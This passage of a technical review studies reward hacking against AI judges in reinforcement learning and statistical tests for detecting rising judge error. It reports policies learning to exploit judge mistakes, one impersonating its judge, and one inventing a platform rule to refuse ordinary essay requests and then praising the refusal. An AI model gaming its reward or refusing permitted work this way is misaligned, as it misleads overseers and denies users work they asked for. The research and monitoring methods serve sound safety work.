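This argument compares two reward models, the old best fit and the new one, on the same outputs. A risk test instead compares one judge on two sets of outputs, and the paper's argument does not settle that comparison. The paper claims that the fitted model's loss must be higher on the new outputs than on the old ones, by the definition of a minimizer, but this does not follow. By definition, θ° fits the starting outputs at least as well as any other parameters do, but the starting outputs need not be the easiest to judge. If training widens the difference in quality between the outputs being compared, the same reward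 model may rank them more accurately than before. In the length example, a policy that moved from 50–150 words to 100–180 would not raise the judge's error. Misspecification makes a harmful shift possible, but whether one occurs depends on which outputs the policy moves toward.

The paper proposes retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose answers are now more probable. This needs no new labels. However, the paper's bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to the largest weight, and weights grow quickly with divergence. A divergence of 5 nats corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 150 for one answer, and a comparison's weight is the product of the ratios for its two answers.

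### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Many AI judges are general-purpose language models not fitted to the policy's answers, but they still make mistakes that reinforcement learning can exploit. Wang studied how fast and how far reinforcement learning exploits wrong answers that a frozen judge would have accepted from the start.

The two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the GSM8K problem set. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several answers to the same problem. Each step used eight problems, with eight answers to each. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and had to say yes or no when asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's relative preference for "yes", rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For measurement, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pair so that the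 judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start, then kept it fixed.

Twelve pairs of policy and judge went through this procedure. The table shows the six whose judges came from the Qwen2.5 family. The final false acceptance rate is the average over steps 101 to 150. Accuracy is measured on 200 held-out problems, with the policy always choosing its most probable next token.

| Policy | Judge | False acceptance rate, start | False acceptance rate, end | Held-out accuracy, start | Held-out accuracy, step 150 |
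|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

False acceptance rose in every pair, including the six not shown, while held-out accuracy stayed flat or fell. Average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any pair. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, which came to accept practically everything while the smaller policy's accuracy under it fell from 0.33 to 0.02.

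The false acceptance rate rose at least partly because the wrong answers themselves changed, and not just the problems behind them. As a policy improves, its remaining mistakes come from harder problems, where a judge may be easier to mislead. To control for this, Wang looked at 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every initial sample. The rate rose about as much on these problems as it did overall.

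The wrong answers that the judge accepted looked like ordinary solutions. Of 220 that Wang's study classified, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In the Qwen2.5 pairs, they were shorter than the wrong answers that the judge rejected, so a monitor looking for padded answers would have missed them. A 3-billion-parameter judge from the Llama family accepted few of the wrong answers that the 1.5-billion-parameter judge had accepted. This fits the covariance argument that training favours whatever the particular judge used in training overrates.

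How far a policy moved in nats was a poor guide to harm. In the two pairs compared in the first section, one policy moved about twice as far as the other before the judge accepted 30% of the wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start. Judge size was no better a guide across model families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 37% (Qwen2.5), 67% (Llama) or 85% (OLMo-2) of the smaller policy's wrong answers that they would originally have rejected.

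Judge error can be roughly calculated from the published numbers, though not from these false acceptance rates alone. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, about 77% of the policy's training answers were wrong at the start, and the judge accepted 16% of those, or 12% of all answers. It also rejected 20% of the right answers, or another 5% of all answers, so judge error was about 17%. Later, in the policy's best stretch, 53% of answers were wrong and the judge accepted 47% of them. These false acceptances alone made up 25% of all answers, so judge error rose by at least 8 points, which makes the shift harmful if the tolerance is 5 points.

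For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the same judge, the calculation is inconclusive about whether the judge's error rose. The error began at about 21%, and roughly half of it came from rejecting correct answers. When the policy was performing best, accepted wrong answers made up 15% of all answers. If the judge was accepting nearly all correct answers by then, its error had fallen even though its false acceptance rate had more than doubled.

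### How far the control experiment goes

Wang ran controls with the answer key as the reward to test whether the judges were responsible for the lack of improvement. After 150 steps, the larger policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems had risen by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. That policy could learn from this recipe, so the judges were the reason it had not improved under them. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.059, so the control does not show that a perfect reward would have done better than the judges within 150 steps.

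The plan was for the judge to score the answers in the control runs without affecting the reward, but Wang reports no acceptance rates for them. These rates matter because sharpening occurs whatever the reward, and the answers a policy already favours might look more convincing to a judge even when they are wrong. Without them, we cannot say how much of the rise in false acceptance came from optimizing against the judge and how much would have happened anyway.

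The study is also small. Each pair had two to four runs, and the control had two runs per policy. Only two of the four runs with the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge recorded KL divergence on sampled answers. The judges answered without reasoning first. Most of the parsing mistakes noted in the first section came from this same pair, where they affected 12 of the 50 answers that Wang checked, so the pair's actual false acceptance rate is lower than the rate in the table.

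An AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking all the figures and numbers and reading all the answer samples. The paper describes its plans and the deviations from them in unusual detail, but independent replication would be especially useful.

### Stronger policies and judges that reason

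The basic pattern also appears with much larger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics. The judge, a frozen and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts.

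Over three runs, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then declined. With an answer checker as the reward, the peak was 77%. These runs are closer to the constructed example than Wang's are, because training against the judge improved accuracy before reducing it.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when its verdicts match correctness perfectly and 0 when they are no better than chance. The coefficient fell steadily, but that alone would not establish a harmful shift in the sense used here. In the constructed example, the coefficient drops from 0.58 to 0.42 by w = 4, while judge error rises by only one point. Rising reward combined with falling accuracy is stronger evidence, because judge error is at least as large as the gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and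 the share that are right, and that gap kept growing in these runs.

The policy used cruder tricks than in Wang's runs. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included commentary that impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights never changed. A frozen judge can seem to deteriorate when the policy has learned to produce inputs that the judge handles badly.

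These runs also show a limit of the covariance formula. It treats each prompt separately, but a neural network applies what it learns on one prompt to others. When an answer checker supplied the reward, the policy scored much better on its training problems than on new ones, and the difference was smaller when the judge supplied it. Kenton and colleagues infer that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question. A mistake that the judge rewards on a few training prompts may therefore spread faster than the formula predicts.

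Training a critic alongside the policy reduced the problem. The critic argues against each solution before the judge decides, and earns a reward when the judge rejects the solution. In four runs, the judge's correlation with correctness lasted much longer, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. The critic changes e(x) itself, because the judge now sees an objection along with each solution. It can also make e(x) worse. Without a length limit, the critic learned to win on almost every problem by writing long arguments.

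*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks with no answer key, such as following open-ended instructions. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of a human to score responses. They fine-tuned smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, trained policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps, and then used the large model to score the policies' responses.

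Judges that gave a score without reasoning first all failed in the end. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the large model's scores for them fell. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the large model's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tried with the largest of these judges.

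Agreement measured before training did not predict which judges would lead to overoptimization. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, or 89.7 when it also received a marking guide for each task. Both versions led to severe overoptimization. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring had a lower agreement of 85.9, yet the large model's scores for the policies trained against it kept rising. We would expect this from the covariance argument. Agreement is averaged over a fixed set of answers, which may include very few of the highest-scoring answers that the policy can find, and the outcome of training depends on the judge's errors on those answers.

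But the reasoning judge's success was misleading. When Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs of one of these policies, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it invented a platform rule against writing essays, declined, added text to make its response look finished, and then praised the refusal as correct. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. The large model gave these refusals high scores even after the researchers tried several times to warn against them in its instructions. The smaller judge was still accurate at the end of training when measured against the large model, but a person who had wanted an essay would have disagreed with both.

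## How does a test alarm only when error has risen?

A risk test has to compare the judge's current error with its original error, and a developer has only estimates of both. The estimate of the original error from the calibration data may be a few points too high or too low, and so may the estimate of the current error from a batch of new labels. To allow for this, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a cautiously high estimate of the original error and a cautiously low estimate of the current one. The test alarms only if the low estimate exceeds the high one by more than the tolerance.

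### The procedure

To apply the test to an AI judge, we treat the judge as the deployed model. Its inputs are prompts paired with the current policy's answers, and the correct labels are human verdicts on a random sample of those answers.

1. Choose a loss that measures how far the judge's verdict is from the human label. The loss must have a known maximum.
2. Choose a tolerance ε and an acceptable probability δ of ever raising a false alarm. The null hypothesis is that Rₜ ≤ R₀ + ε.
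3. From the calibration data, compute an upper confidence bound U on the original error R₀. The chance that R₀ is above U should be at most δ/2.
4. As human labels on current answers arrive, compute a lower confidence bound Lₙ on the current error from the n labels so far. The chance that Lₙ is ever above the current error, at any n, should be at most δ/2.
5. Raise an alarm when Lₙ > U + ε.

The loss needs a maximum because a rare but enormous loss could dominate the average without appearing in any sample of reasonable size. A loss that counts 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement has a maximum of 1.

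Suppose the judge in the constructed example disagrees with 200 of 1,000 calibration labels, which matches its true error of 0.20. The simplest upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the observed average of n labels by more than √(ln(1/α)/2n) with probability at most α. With δ = 5%, each bound gets α = 2.5%, so the margin for 1,000 labels is √(3.69/2,000), or 0.043. The upper bound U is therefore 0.243, and adding the tolerance of 0.05 gives an alarm threshold of 0.293.

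### Why false alarms are rare

Suppose that the shift is benign, so Rₜ ≤ R₀ + ε, and that both confidence bounds hold. Then for every n,

Lₙ ≤ Rₜ ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U + ε,

and the alarm condition never occurs. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail. The upper bound fails with probability at most δ/2, and so does the lower bound over the whole period of monitoring. The chance that one or the other fails is at most the sum of the two, which is δ. This last step is called a union bound, and it holds whether or not the two failures are related.

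The proof doesn't depend on what the outputs look like or how much they have changed. If a policy doubled the length of its answers or started writing in French, the test would probably not raise an alarm as long as the judge disagreed with people at about the same rate as before.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, so the test can still miss harmful shifts. In the constructed example, a judge error between 0.25 and 0.293 is harmful by definition, but the test will probably never detect it, because Lₙ approaches the true error as labels accumulate and that error is below the 0.293 threshold. In the 100-step run, judge error passes 0.25 at step 74 but does not reach 0.293 until step 90. More labels on current answers cannot close this gap, which comes from uncertainty about the original error. With 5,000 calibration labels, the margin shrinks to 0.019 and the threshold falls to 0.269,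 which judge error reaches at step 82.

The 5% also covers the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. A developer who monitors many training runs with the same calibration set should expect the false alarms to cluster. Most calibration sets give a valid threshold for every run, but an unlucky one gives a threshold too low for all of them.

### Checking the labels more than once

Step 4 requires a bound that holds at every sample size n. An ordinary confidence bound holds only at one sample size, chosen in advance. If a developer recomputes it after each batch of labels and stops at the first alarming result, each recomputation adds another chance of a false alarm.

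Podkopaev and Ramdas used simulated yes-or-no data with a true average of 0.6 to show that repeatedly recalculating a bound makes it more likely to be wrong at some point. They chose a textbook lower bound that should exceed the true average 10% of the time. When they calculated it once per stream, it exceeded the true average in about 10% of streams. When they recalculated it as each stream grew to 1,000 observations, it had soon exceeded the true average at least once in more than 10% of streams.

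Two more recent papers measured this failure in evaluations that use language models as judges. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 streams of agent results with random human checks and recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 results. The interval contained the true success rate every time in only 53.5% of the streams. *Who Drifted* applied a common industry practice to a judge that had not changed. The judge kept re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled answers, and after every new score, a test at the 5% level compared the judge's recent gap to the human labels with its original gap. This test raised false alarms on 75% of streams of assistant responses and 67% of streams of summaries. A test designed to keep the false-alarm rate within 10% under repeated checks raised them on 3% of both.

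Developers could instead divide the false-alarm budget among the checks. If each check gets half the share of the one before, the budget never runs out, but the shares shrink so quickly that the bound stops improving as data accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried shares that fall with the square of the number of checks. The resulting bounds improved with more data but remained looser than bounds built for continuous monitoring.

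Such a bound is called a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain it. The developer can therefore check after every label, stop whenever the result seems clear, or continue longer than planned. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found that these intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones. Width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so doubling it is equivalent to having a quarter of the labels.

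### Betting on disagreement

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives confidence sequences from an imaginary betting game. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each human label arrives, bets some of it that the judge is wrong. The odds would make the game fair if judge error equalled a chosen value. If the bettor wins a lot of money, that value is probably too low.

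In the constructed example, let the chosen value be the alarm threshold, 0.293. Suppose the bettor picks a stake that multiplies the money by 1.129 after each disagreement and by 0.947 after each agreement. If judge error is 0.293, the average multiplier is 0.293 × 1.129 + 0.707 × 0.947, which is 1 after rounding, so the bettor neither gains nor loses on average. If judge error is lower, the bettor loses money on average.

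In a fair game, a bettor who starts with one unit has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, the bettor could come out ahead on average by stopping at 40. Reaching 40 is therefore evidence at the 2.5% level that judge error is above 0.293, regardless of how many labels it took or how often anyone looked.

To get a full confidence sequence, we play one game for every possible value of judge error and discard each value once the money in its game reaches 40. The smallest value left is the lower bound Lₙ. We need only the game at the threshold for the alarm.

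This test uses the same mathematics as the ideal raw shift test in the second section, which also multiplies ratios until the product is large enough. The multiplier 1.129 is the probability of a disagreement at w = 16 (0.331) divided by its probability at the threshold (0.293), and 0.947 is the same ratio for an agreement. The shift test's ratios compare the probability of the text under two policies, whereas the bettor's ratios depend only on how probable a disagreement is under two levels of judge error. A change in the text that leaves disagreements equally common therefore earns the bettor nothing.

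At w = 4, where the shift is benign, each label shrinks the bettor's money by about 1.7% on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 40 is below one in a billion. At w = 16, the money grows by only 0.0033 nats per label, so reaching 40 takes about 1,100 labels.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on the stake. At w = 64, where judge error is 0.59, the test would need about 75 labels with the same cautious stake, but about 19 with a stake suited to that error. Because a developer does not know the error in advance, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the stake as labels arrive. The game stays fair as long as the bettor fixes each stake before seeing the next label.

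### How many labels the constructed example needs

Suppose training stops at a given w while people label a random sample of n of the policy's answers. With a Hoeffding bound and a single look at the data, the test alarms if the observed error minus a margin of √(3.69/(2n)) is above the threshold. At w = 16, the true error is 0.331, which is 0.038 above the threshold, and the margin falls to 0.038 at about 1,300 labels. At w = 64, the margin falls to the size of the gap between the true error and the threshold at about 21 labels.

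The table compares three kinds of lower bound. The closed-form bound comes from a formula by Howard and colleagues. For losses between 0 and 1, its margin is 0.85√((ln ln(2n) + 3.84)/n) at the 2.5% level, and the bound holds at every n. The betting rows assume the best possible stake, so an adaptive bettor would need more labels than those rows show.

| Calibration labels | Threshold | Lower bound | Labels at w = 16 | Labels at w = 64 |
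|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.293 | Hoeffding, one look | 1,300 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.293 | Closed form, unlimited looks | 3,050 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 0.293 | Betting, best stake, unlimited looks | 1,100 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 0.269 | Hoeffding, one look | 490 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 0.269 | Closed form, unlimited looks | 1,130 | 37 |
| 5,000 | 0.269 | Betting, best stake, unlimited looks | 400 | 16 |

There is no column for w = 4 because the null hypothesis is true there and no number of labels should produce an alarm.

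The Hoeffding figures assume that the observed error equals the true error. In a real sample, the observed error will be lower than the true error about half the time, so 1,300 labels give only an even chance of an alarm. A 90% chance would take about 2,700 labels. Howard and colleagues recommend their closed-form bound only where simplicity is vital, because numerical methods give tighter bounds.

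Much of the labeling requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable losses possible, those of a judge that is wrong half the time. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time has less variable losses, so a bound that accounts for this is tighter. An exact binomial calculation gives U = 0.226 instead of 0.243 from the same 1,000 calibration labels. This lowers the threshold to 0.276, and a bettor with the best stake then needs just over 500 labels at w = 16. The improvement is larger for more accurate judges. For a judge that is wrong 2% of the time, the calibration margin falls from 0.043 to about 0.011.

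Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit on the error instead of a rise from its original value. If the developers decide that judge error above 0.25 is unacceptable whatever the original error was, they need no calibration bound, and the whole 5% can go to the lower bound. A single look with Hoeffding's inequality then takes about 230 labels at w = 16 instead of 1,300. This works only if the developers can justify the limit without first measuring the original error.

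All these counts assume a fixed policy. The 100-step run samples 1,024 answers per step, so labelling every answer from one step would still give fewer than 1,300 labels, and the policy would have changed before people finished. When labels come from many steps, the test estimates the running risk, which mixes early answers with late ones and can hide a recent rise. Later sections cover this problem and ways to use fewer labels.

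### Why the labelled answers must be a random sample

The lower bound applies only to the population the labelled answers come from. If those answers are not a random sample of current outputs, the test can alarm when error has not risen, or miss a sharp rise.

Suppose people review only the answers the judge rejected, perhaps because somebody appealed. In the constructed example, a quarter of rejected answers are right at every value of w, since training shrinks both rejected groups by the same factor. The reviewers would measure an error of 25% throughout the run, below the threshold, even at w = 64, where the judge is wrong about 59% of all answers.

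Reviewing the highest-scoring answers is a sensible way to look for exploits, but it causes the opposite problem, false alarms. At w = 4, the top tenth of answers by score includes all of the rare wrong kind. The judge is wrong about 62% of that tenth but only 21% of all answers, so a risk test applied to that tenth would alarm during a benign shift.

Some answers can have a higher chance of being sampled for human review than others. If the developer chooses the probabilities before seeing the human labels and records them, weighting each label by the inverse of its answer's probability corrects for the unequal sampling. Ameur and colleagues prove that an estimate weighted this way is unbiased even if the model they use to predict unseen labels is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges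 that were systematically biased, that made highly correlated errors, or that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The method's guarantee held in all three settings because it depends on the random selection of answers for human review, not on the judges' accuracy.

Reusing the calibration labels can give a badly wrong estimate of accuracy after the policy changes. Lee and colleagues describe a correction that estimates accuracy from the share of answers a judge accepts, using the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers measured at calibration. In the constructed example, the judge initially accepts 83% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. At w = 16 it accepts 97% of all answers, and the correction gives (0.97 − 0.25)/(0.83 − 0.25), or an accuracy of 123%, when the true figure is 65%. The correction fails because the policy has learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts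 more often.

Ameur and colleagues found a milder version of this failure among agents that nobody had trained against the judge. On a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, they gave the correction the exact calibration rates, so those rates had no sampling error. The corrected success rates were still biased by as much as 0.245, and the correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. With randomly selected human labels, the largest bias was below 0.003.

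The calibration labels must also be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to choose or adjust the judge. For example, Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their judge to 1,024 labelled answers. If those answers were reused for calibration, the judge's error would probably look too low, which would lower U and make false alarms more likely. The people labelling current answers must apply the same standard as those who labelled the calibration data, or the test may respond to a change in the labellers.

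### An implementation

MAPIE, a Python library for quantifying the uncertainty of predictions, includes a maintained implementation called RiskMonitoring. According to MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing*, RiskMonitoring's defaults match most of the constructed example, with a 5% false-alarm level split evenly between the two bounds, a tolerance of 0.05, and a Hoeffding upper bound on the reference data. It uses a variance-adaptive confidence sequence from Howard and colleagues for the current data. To monitor a judge, the developer would enter human verdicts as the true labels and the judge's verdicts as the predictions.

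A worked example in MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* uses a simple classifier with an alarm threshold of 0.130. It feeds the monitor 800 labelled cases in batches of 25. The monitor raises no alarm on a stable stream, but it does on two streams whose distribution starts to change halfway through, one abruptly and one slowly.

The software's alarm indicator can switch off after a real alarm, because it only shows whether the latest lower bound is above the threshold. The procedure by Podkopaev and Ramdas counts the first crossing as the alarm, so a developer should record it. The formula for the guarantee in MAPIE's *Exchangeability Tests* is wrong and could also mislead a developer. δ limits the probability of an alarm if current error is within the tolerance, but the formula makes it a limit on the probability that current error is within the tolerance.

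### Simulations and image experiments

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the method on a simulated classification problem with two overlapping classes. At calibration, 25% of cases belonged to class 1. They then changed that share without changing what the cases in each class looked like. Their formulas give a classifier error of 12.7% at calibration, which falls to 8.7% if class 1 shrinks to 10% of cases. If class 1 grows, the error rises, and the increase exceeds their tolerance of 5 points once the share passes about 44%. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

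The experiment covered 20 values of the class 1 share, with up to 2,000 new cases and 250 repetitions for each. Tests using the variance-adaptive bounds detected harmful shifts more often than tests using Hoeffding's inequality, and needed fewer cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, the variance-adaptive upper bound was only about 0.025 above the estimated error.

In another simulation, the class 1 share rose from 25% to 85%, by 10 points every 200 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider their betting bound invalid here because it assumes that all cases have the same expected loss. They instead used the sequence by Howard and colleagues, which tracks the running risk, and it consistently detected the harmful rise. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) later extended betting to such conditions, using it to monitor bounded risks in changing data streams with almost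 no assumptions about the change.

In their image experiments, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag line. With a tolerance of 10 points, only shifting was consistently harmful, and five retrained networks gave the same result. To a person, shifting looks like the mildest of the three changes because the digit itself stays the same, so how large a change looked was a poor guide to whether it reduced the classifier's accuracy.

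One experiment on colour photographs monitored a system that outputs a set of possible labels and counts as wrong if the set omits the correct one. The experiment added fog at three levels and set the tolerance at 5 points. Only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. All three levels changed the images enough for a person to notice, so a sensitive raw shift test would presumably have alarmed at each.

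### Labels do not help if the null hypothesis is wrong

Podkopaev and Ramdas also examined *conformal test martingales*, an established method for detecting change in a stream of labelled data. The method scores each new case on how well the prediction matched the label, then ranks that score among all scores so far. If nothing is changing, every rank is equally likely. A bettor wagers that low ranks will be more common than this, and the test alarms when the bettor's money passes a limit. Although the test uses labels and tracks prediction quality, it is a raw shift test, because its null hypothesis is that the order of the cases carries no information.

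They ran it on two slow drifts in the simulated classification problem. In the benign one, the class 1 share rose from 10% to 45%, and in the harmful one from 50% to 85%. The test behaved much the same in both. Working through the formulas again shows that each drift raises the classifier's error by about 9 points from its starting level. The error ends about 5 points above the calibration error in the benign drift and about 16 points above it in the harmful one. A test that compares each case only with earlier cases in the same stream cannot distinguish the two drifts, because neither stream contains the calibration error.

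The test also failed to alarm when a harmful shift was present from the first case, because the ranks showed no trend. Even when 100 normal cases came first, it missed the shift in many of the 50 runs. Podkopaev and Ramdas add that evidence of a real change can fade as the shifted data become the norm.

To test whether an AI judge's error has risen, a developer has to use human labels to compare the judge's current error with its calibration error. Without that comparison, a developer could label a thousand current answers and still use a test that alarms at a harmless change, or one that misses a judge that was unreliable from the start of monitoring.

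### No test yet against an optimized policy

The shifts in Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments arose independently of the model's scores, as did the translations in the experiment by LeVine and colleagues. Podkopaev and Ramdas did not include a policy trained against the model under test.

The false-alarm guarantee should still hold despite this difference. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that cases are independent, which fails in training because the scores of earlier answers shape the policy that writes later ones. But the confidence sequences by Howard and colleagues work without independent data or a constant average. They track the average of the losses expected at each point, given everything so far. If the developer keeps choosing answers for human review at random, the policy can adapt to the judge in any way without making false alarms more likely.

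It is less certain how quickly the test would detect a real exploit. In the constructed example, the test needs 1,300 labels at w = 16 and 21 at w = 64, which suggests that detection speed depends heavily on how far the exploit has spread. Real policies may spread an exploit faster or more slowly than the invented one, and labels gathered before it spread will delay the alarm. The test also treats human verdicts as correct. If a wrong answer persuades both the judge and the human labeller, the test counts this as agreement, and training that favours persuasive answers could make such cases more common.

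## Which rise in error should count as harmful?

Podkopaev and Ramdas let the user choose the loss, and that choice can determine whether a risk test raises an alarm. During a single shift, one measure of judge error can fall while another stays flat and a third more than doubles.

### One shift, three verdicts

A simpler version of the constructed example shows how this happens. It leaves out the rare kind of answer that scores extra high, so 10% of the starting policy's answers are wrong and accepted, and every accepted answer scores 1. Everything else stays the same.

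| | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 50% | 71.4% | 80% |
| Right, rejected | 10% | 3.6% | 1% |
| Wrong, rejected | 30% | 10.7% | 3% |
| Wrong, accepted | 10% | 14.3% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| **Total disagreement** | **0.20** | **0.18** | **0.17** |
| **Share of accepted answers that are right** | **0.83** | **0.83** | **0.83** |
| **False acceptance rate** | **0.25** | **0.57** | **0.84** |

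With a tolerance of 0.05, the shift at w = 4 is harmful when judged by the false acceptance rate, which rises by 32 points. It is benign by total disagreement, which falls by 2 points, and neutral by the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't change.

The false acceptance rate rises because training removes the wrong answers that the judge rejects, so the wrong answers that remain are mostly ones it accepts. With an accept-or-reject score, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty produces this rise for every judge that accepts some wrong answers and rejects others. If the simplified variant runs for 100 steps up to w = 16, the false acceptance rate exceeds the tolerance by step 10, although accuracy improves until the end. A risk test on this rate with a tight tolerance would therefore raise an alarm almost as readily as a raw shift test.

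It would also need few labels. About 400 of 1,000 calibration answers are wrong, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an alarm threshold of 0.37. At w = 4, a quarter of answers are wrong, and about 45 wrong answers give an even chance of an alarm, so people would have to label about 180 answers. With total disagreement as the loss, no number of labels should produce an alarm.

### What training reinforces

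Training makes accepted answers more common, so a natural measure is the share of them that are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this share turns a rising reward into falling accuracy. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the judge never rejects a right answer, accuracy is p(1 − q), and its rate of change is

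(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q).

When the second term outweighs the first, accuracy falls while the reward rises. In the simplified variant, q stays at 0.17, so the second term is zero. The judge rejects some right answers, but accuracy still rises throughout. In the original example, q climbs from 0.17 to 0.21 at w = 4 and 0.33 at w = 16, and accuracy eventually falls.

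Moya and colleagues also warn that q can fall while accepted wrong answers become more common, because the judge accepts more of everything. Their correction to training therefore targets accepted wrong answers as a share of all outputs. In the simplified variant, that share crosses the tolerance at w = 6, while the policy is still improving, so this measure gives yet another result.

Real checkers can also do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared three kinds of checker and found that a substantial share of the answers each accepted were wrong. But public tests for code caught 82–91% of wrong answers, while constraint checks on logic puzzles caught 35–56% and a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13%. The language model therefore had a false acceptance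 rate of around 90%, yet nearly all the answers it rejected were wrong.

Total disagreement is a sensible measure if accepting a wrong answer does about as much harm as rejecting a right one. In training, accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a code generation experiment that compared two noisy checkers that were equally good at separating right from wrong programs. Models trained with the checker that erred mostly by rejecting scored 16.0, compared with 14.6 for the one that erred mostly by accepting and 20.8 for a clean checker. A developer can build this difference into the loss, for example by counting a false acceptance as 1 and a false rejection as 0.5. In the simplified variant, this weighted error rises slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16 at w = 4, while plain disagreement falls.

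Recording the two kinds of error separately also helps repair the training signal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections for a noisy checker. One needs both error rates and the other needs only the rate of false rejections, and neither rate can be calculated from total disagreement alone.

However, no average error rate fully predicts what training will do. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models against a checker that accepted any number within an interval around the right answer, then halved the interval and placed it entirely on one side of that answer. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training turned out worse, probably because the reward now steadily pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

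### Wrong order within a group

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a suitable loss takes a right and a wrong answer to that prompt and counts an error if the judge scores the wrong one higher.

When a judge can only accept or reject an answer, the result depends on how the loss treats ties. Suppose that, in the simplified variant, we treat all prompts as alike and draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random.

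| | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer scores higher | 62.5% | 40.8% | 15.6% |
| Tie | 33.3% | 56.5% | 83.4% |
| Wrong answer scores higher | 4.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Error if a tie counts as half | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

If only reversals count as errors, the judge is getting better, but if a tie counts as half an error, the shift at w = 4 is harmful because the error has risen by 10 points. A tie doesn't train the policy in either the right or the wrong direction.

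Even without ties, the share of pairs in the right order doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measured how much several reward models improved a policy. The variance of a model's rewards correlated strongly with the improvement, but its accuracy in ordering pairs did not always. In one set of experiments, the average of the variance and the accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of 0.81 with the improvement. A developer who monitors only the order could miss that a judge's scores have bunched together.

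### Errors that a whole group shares

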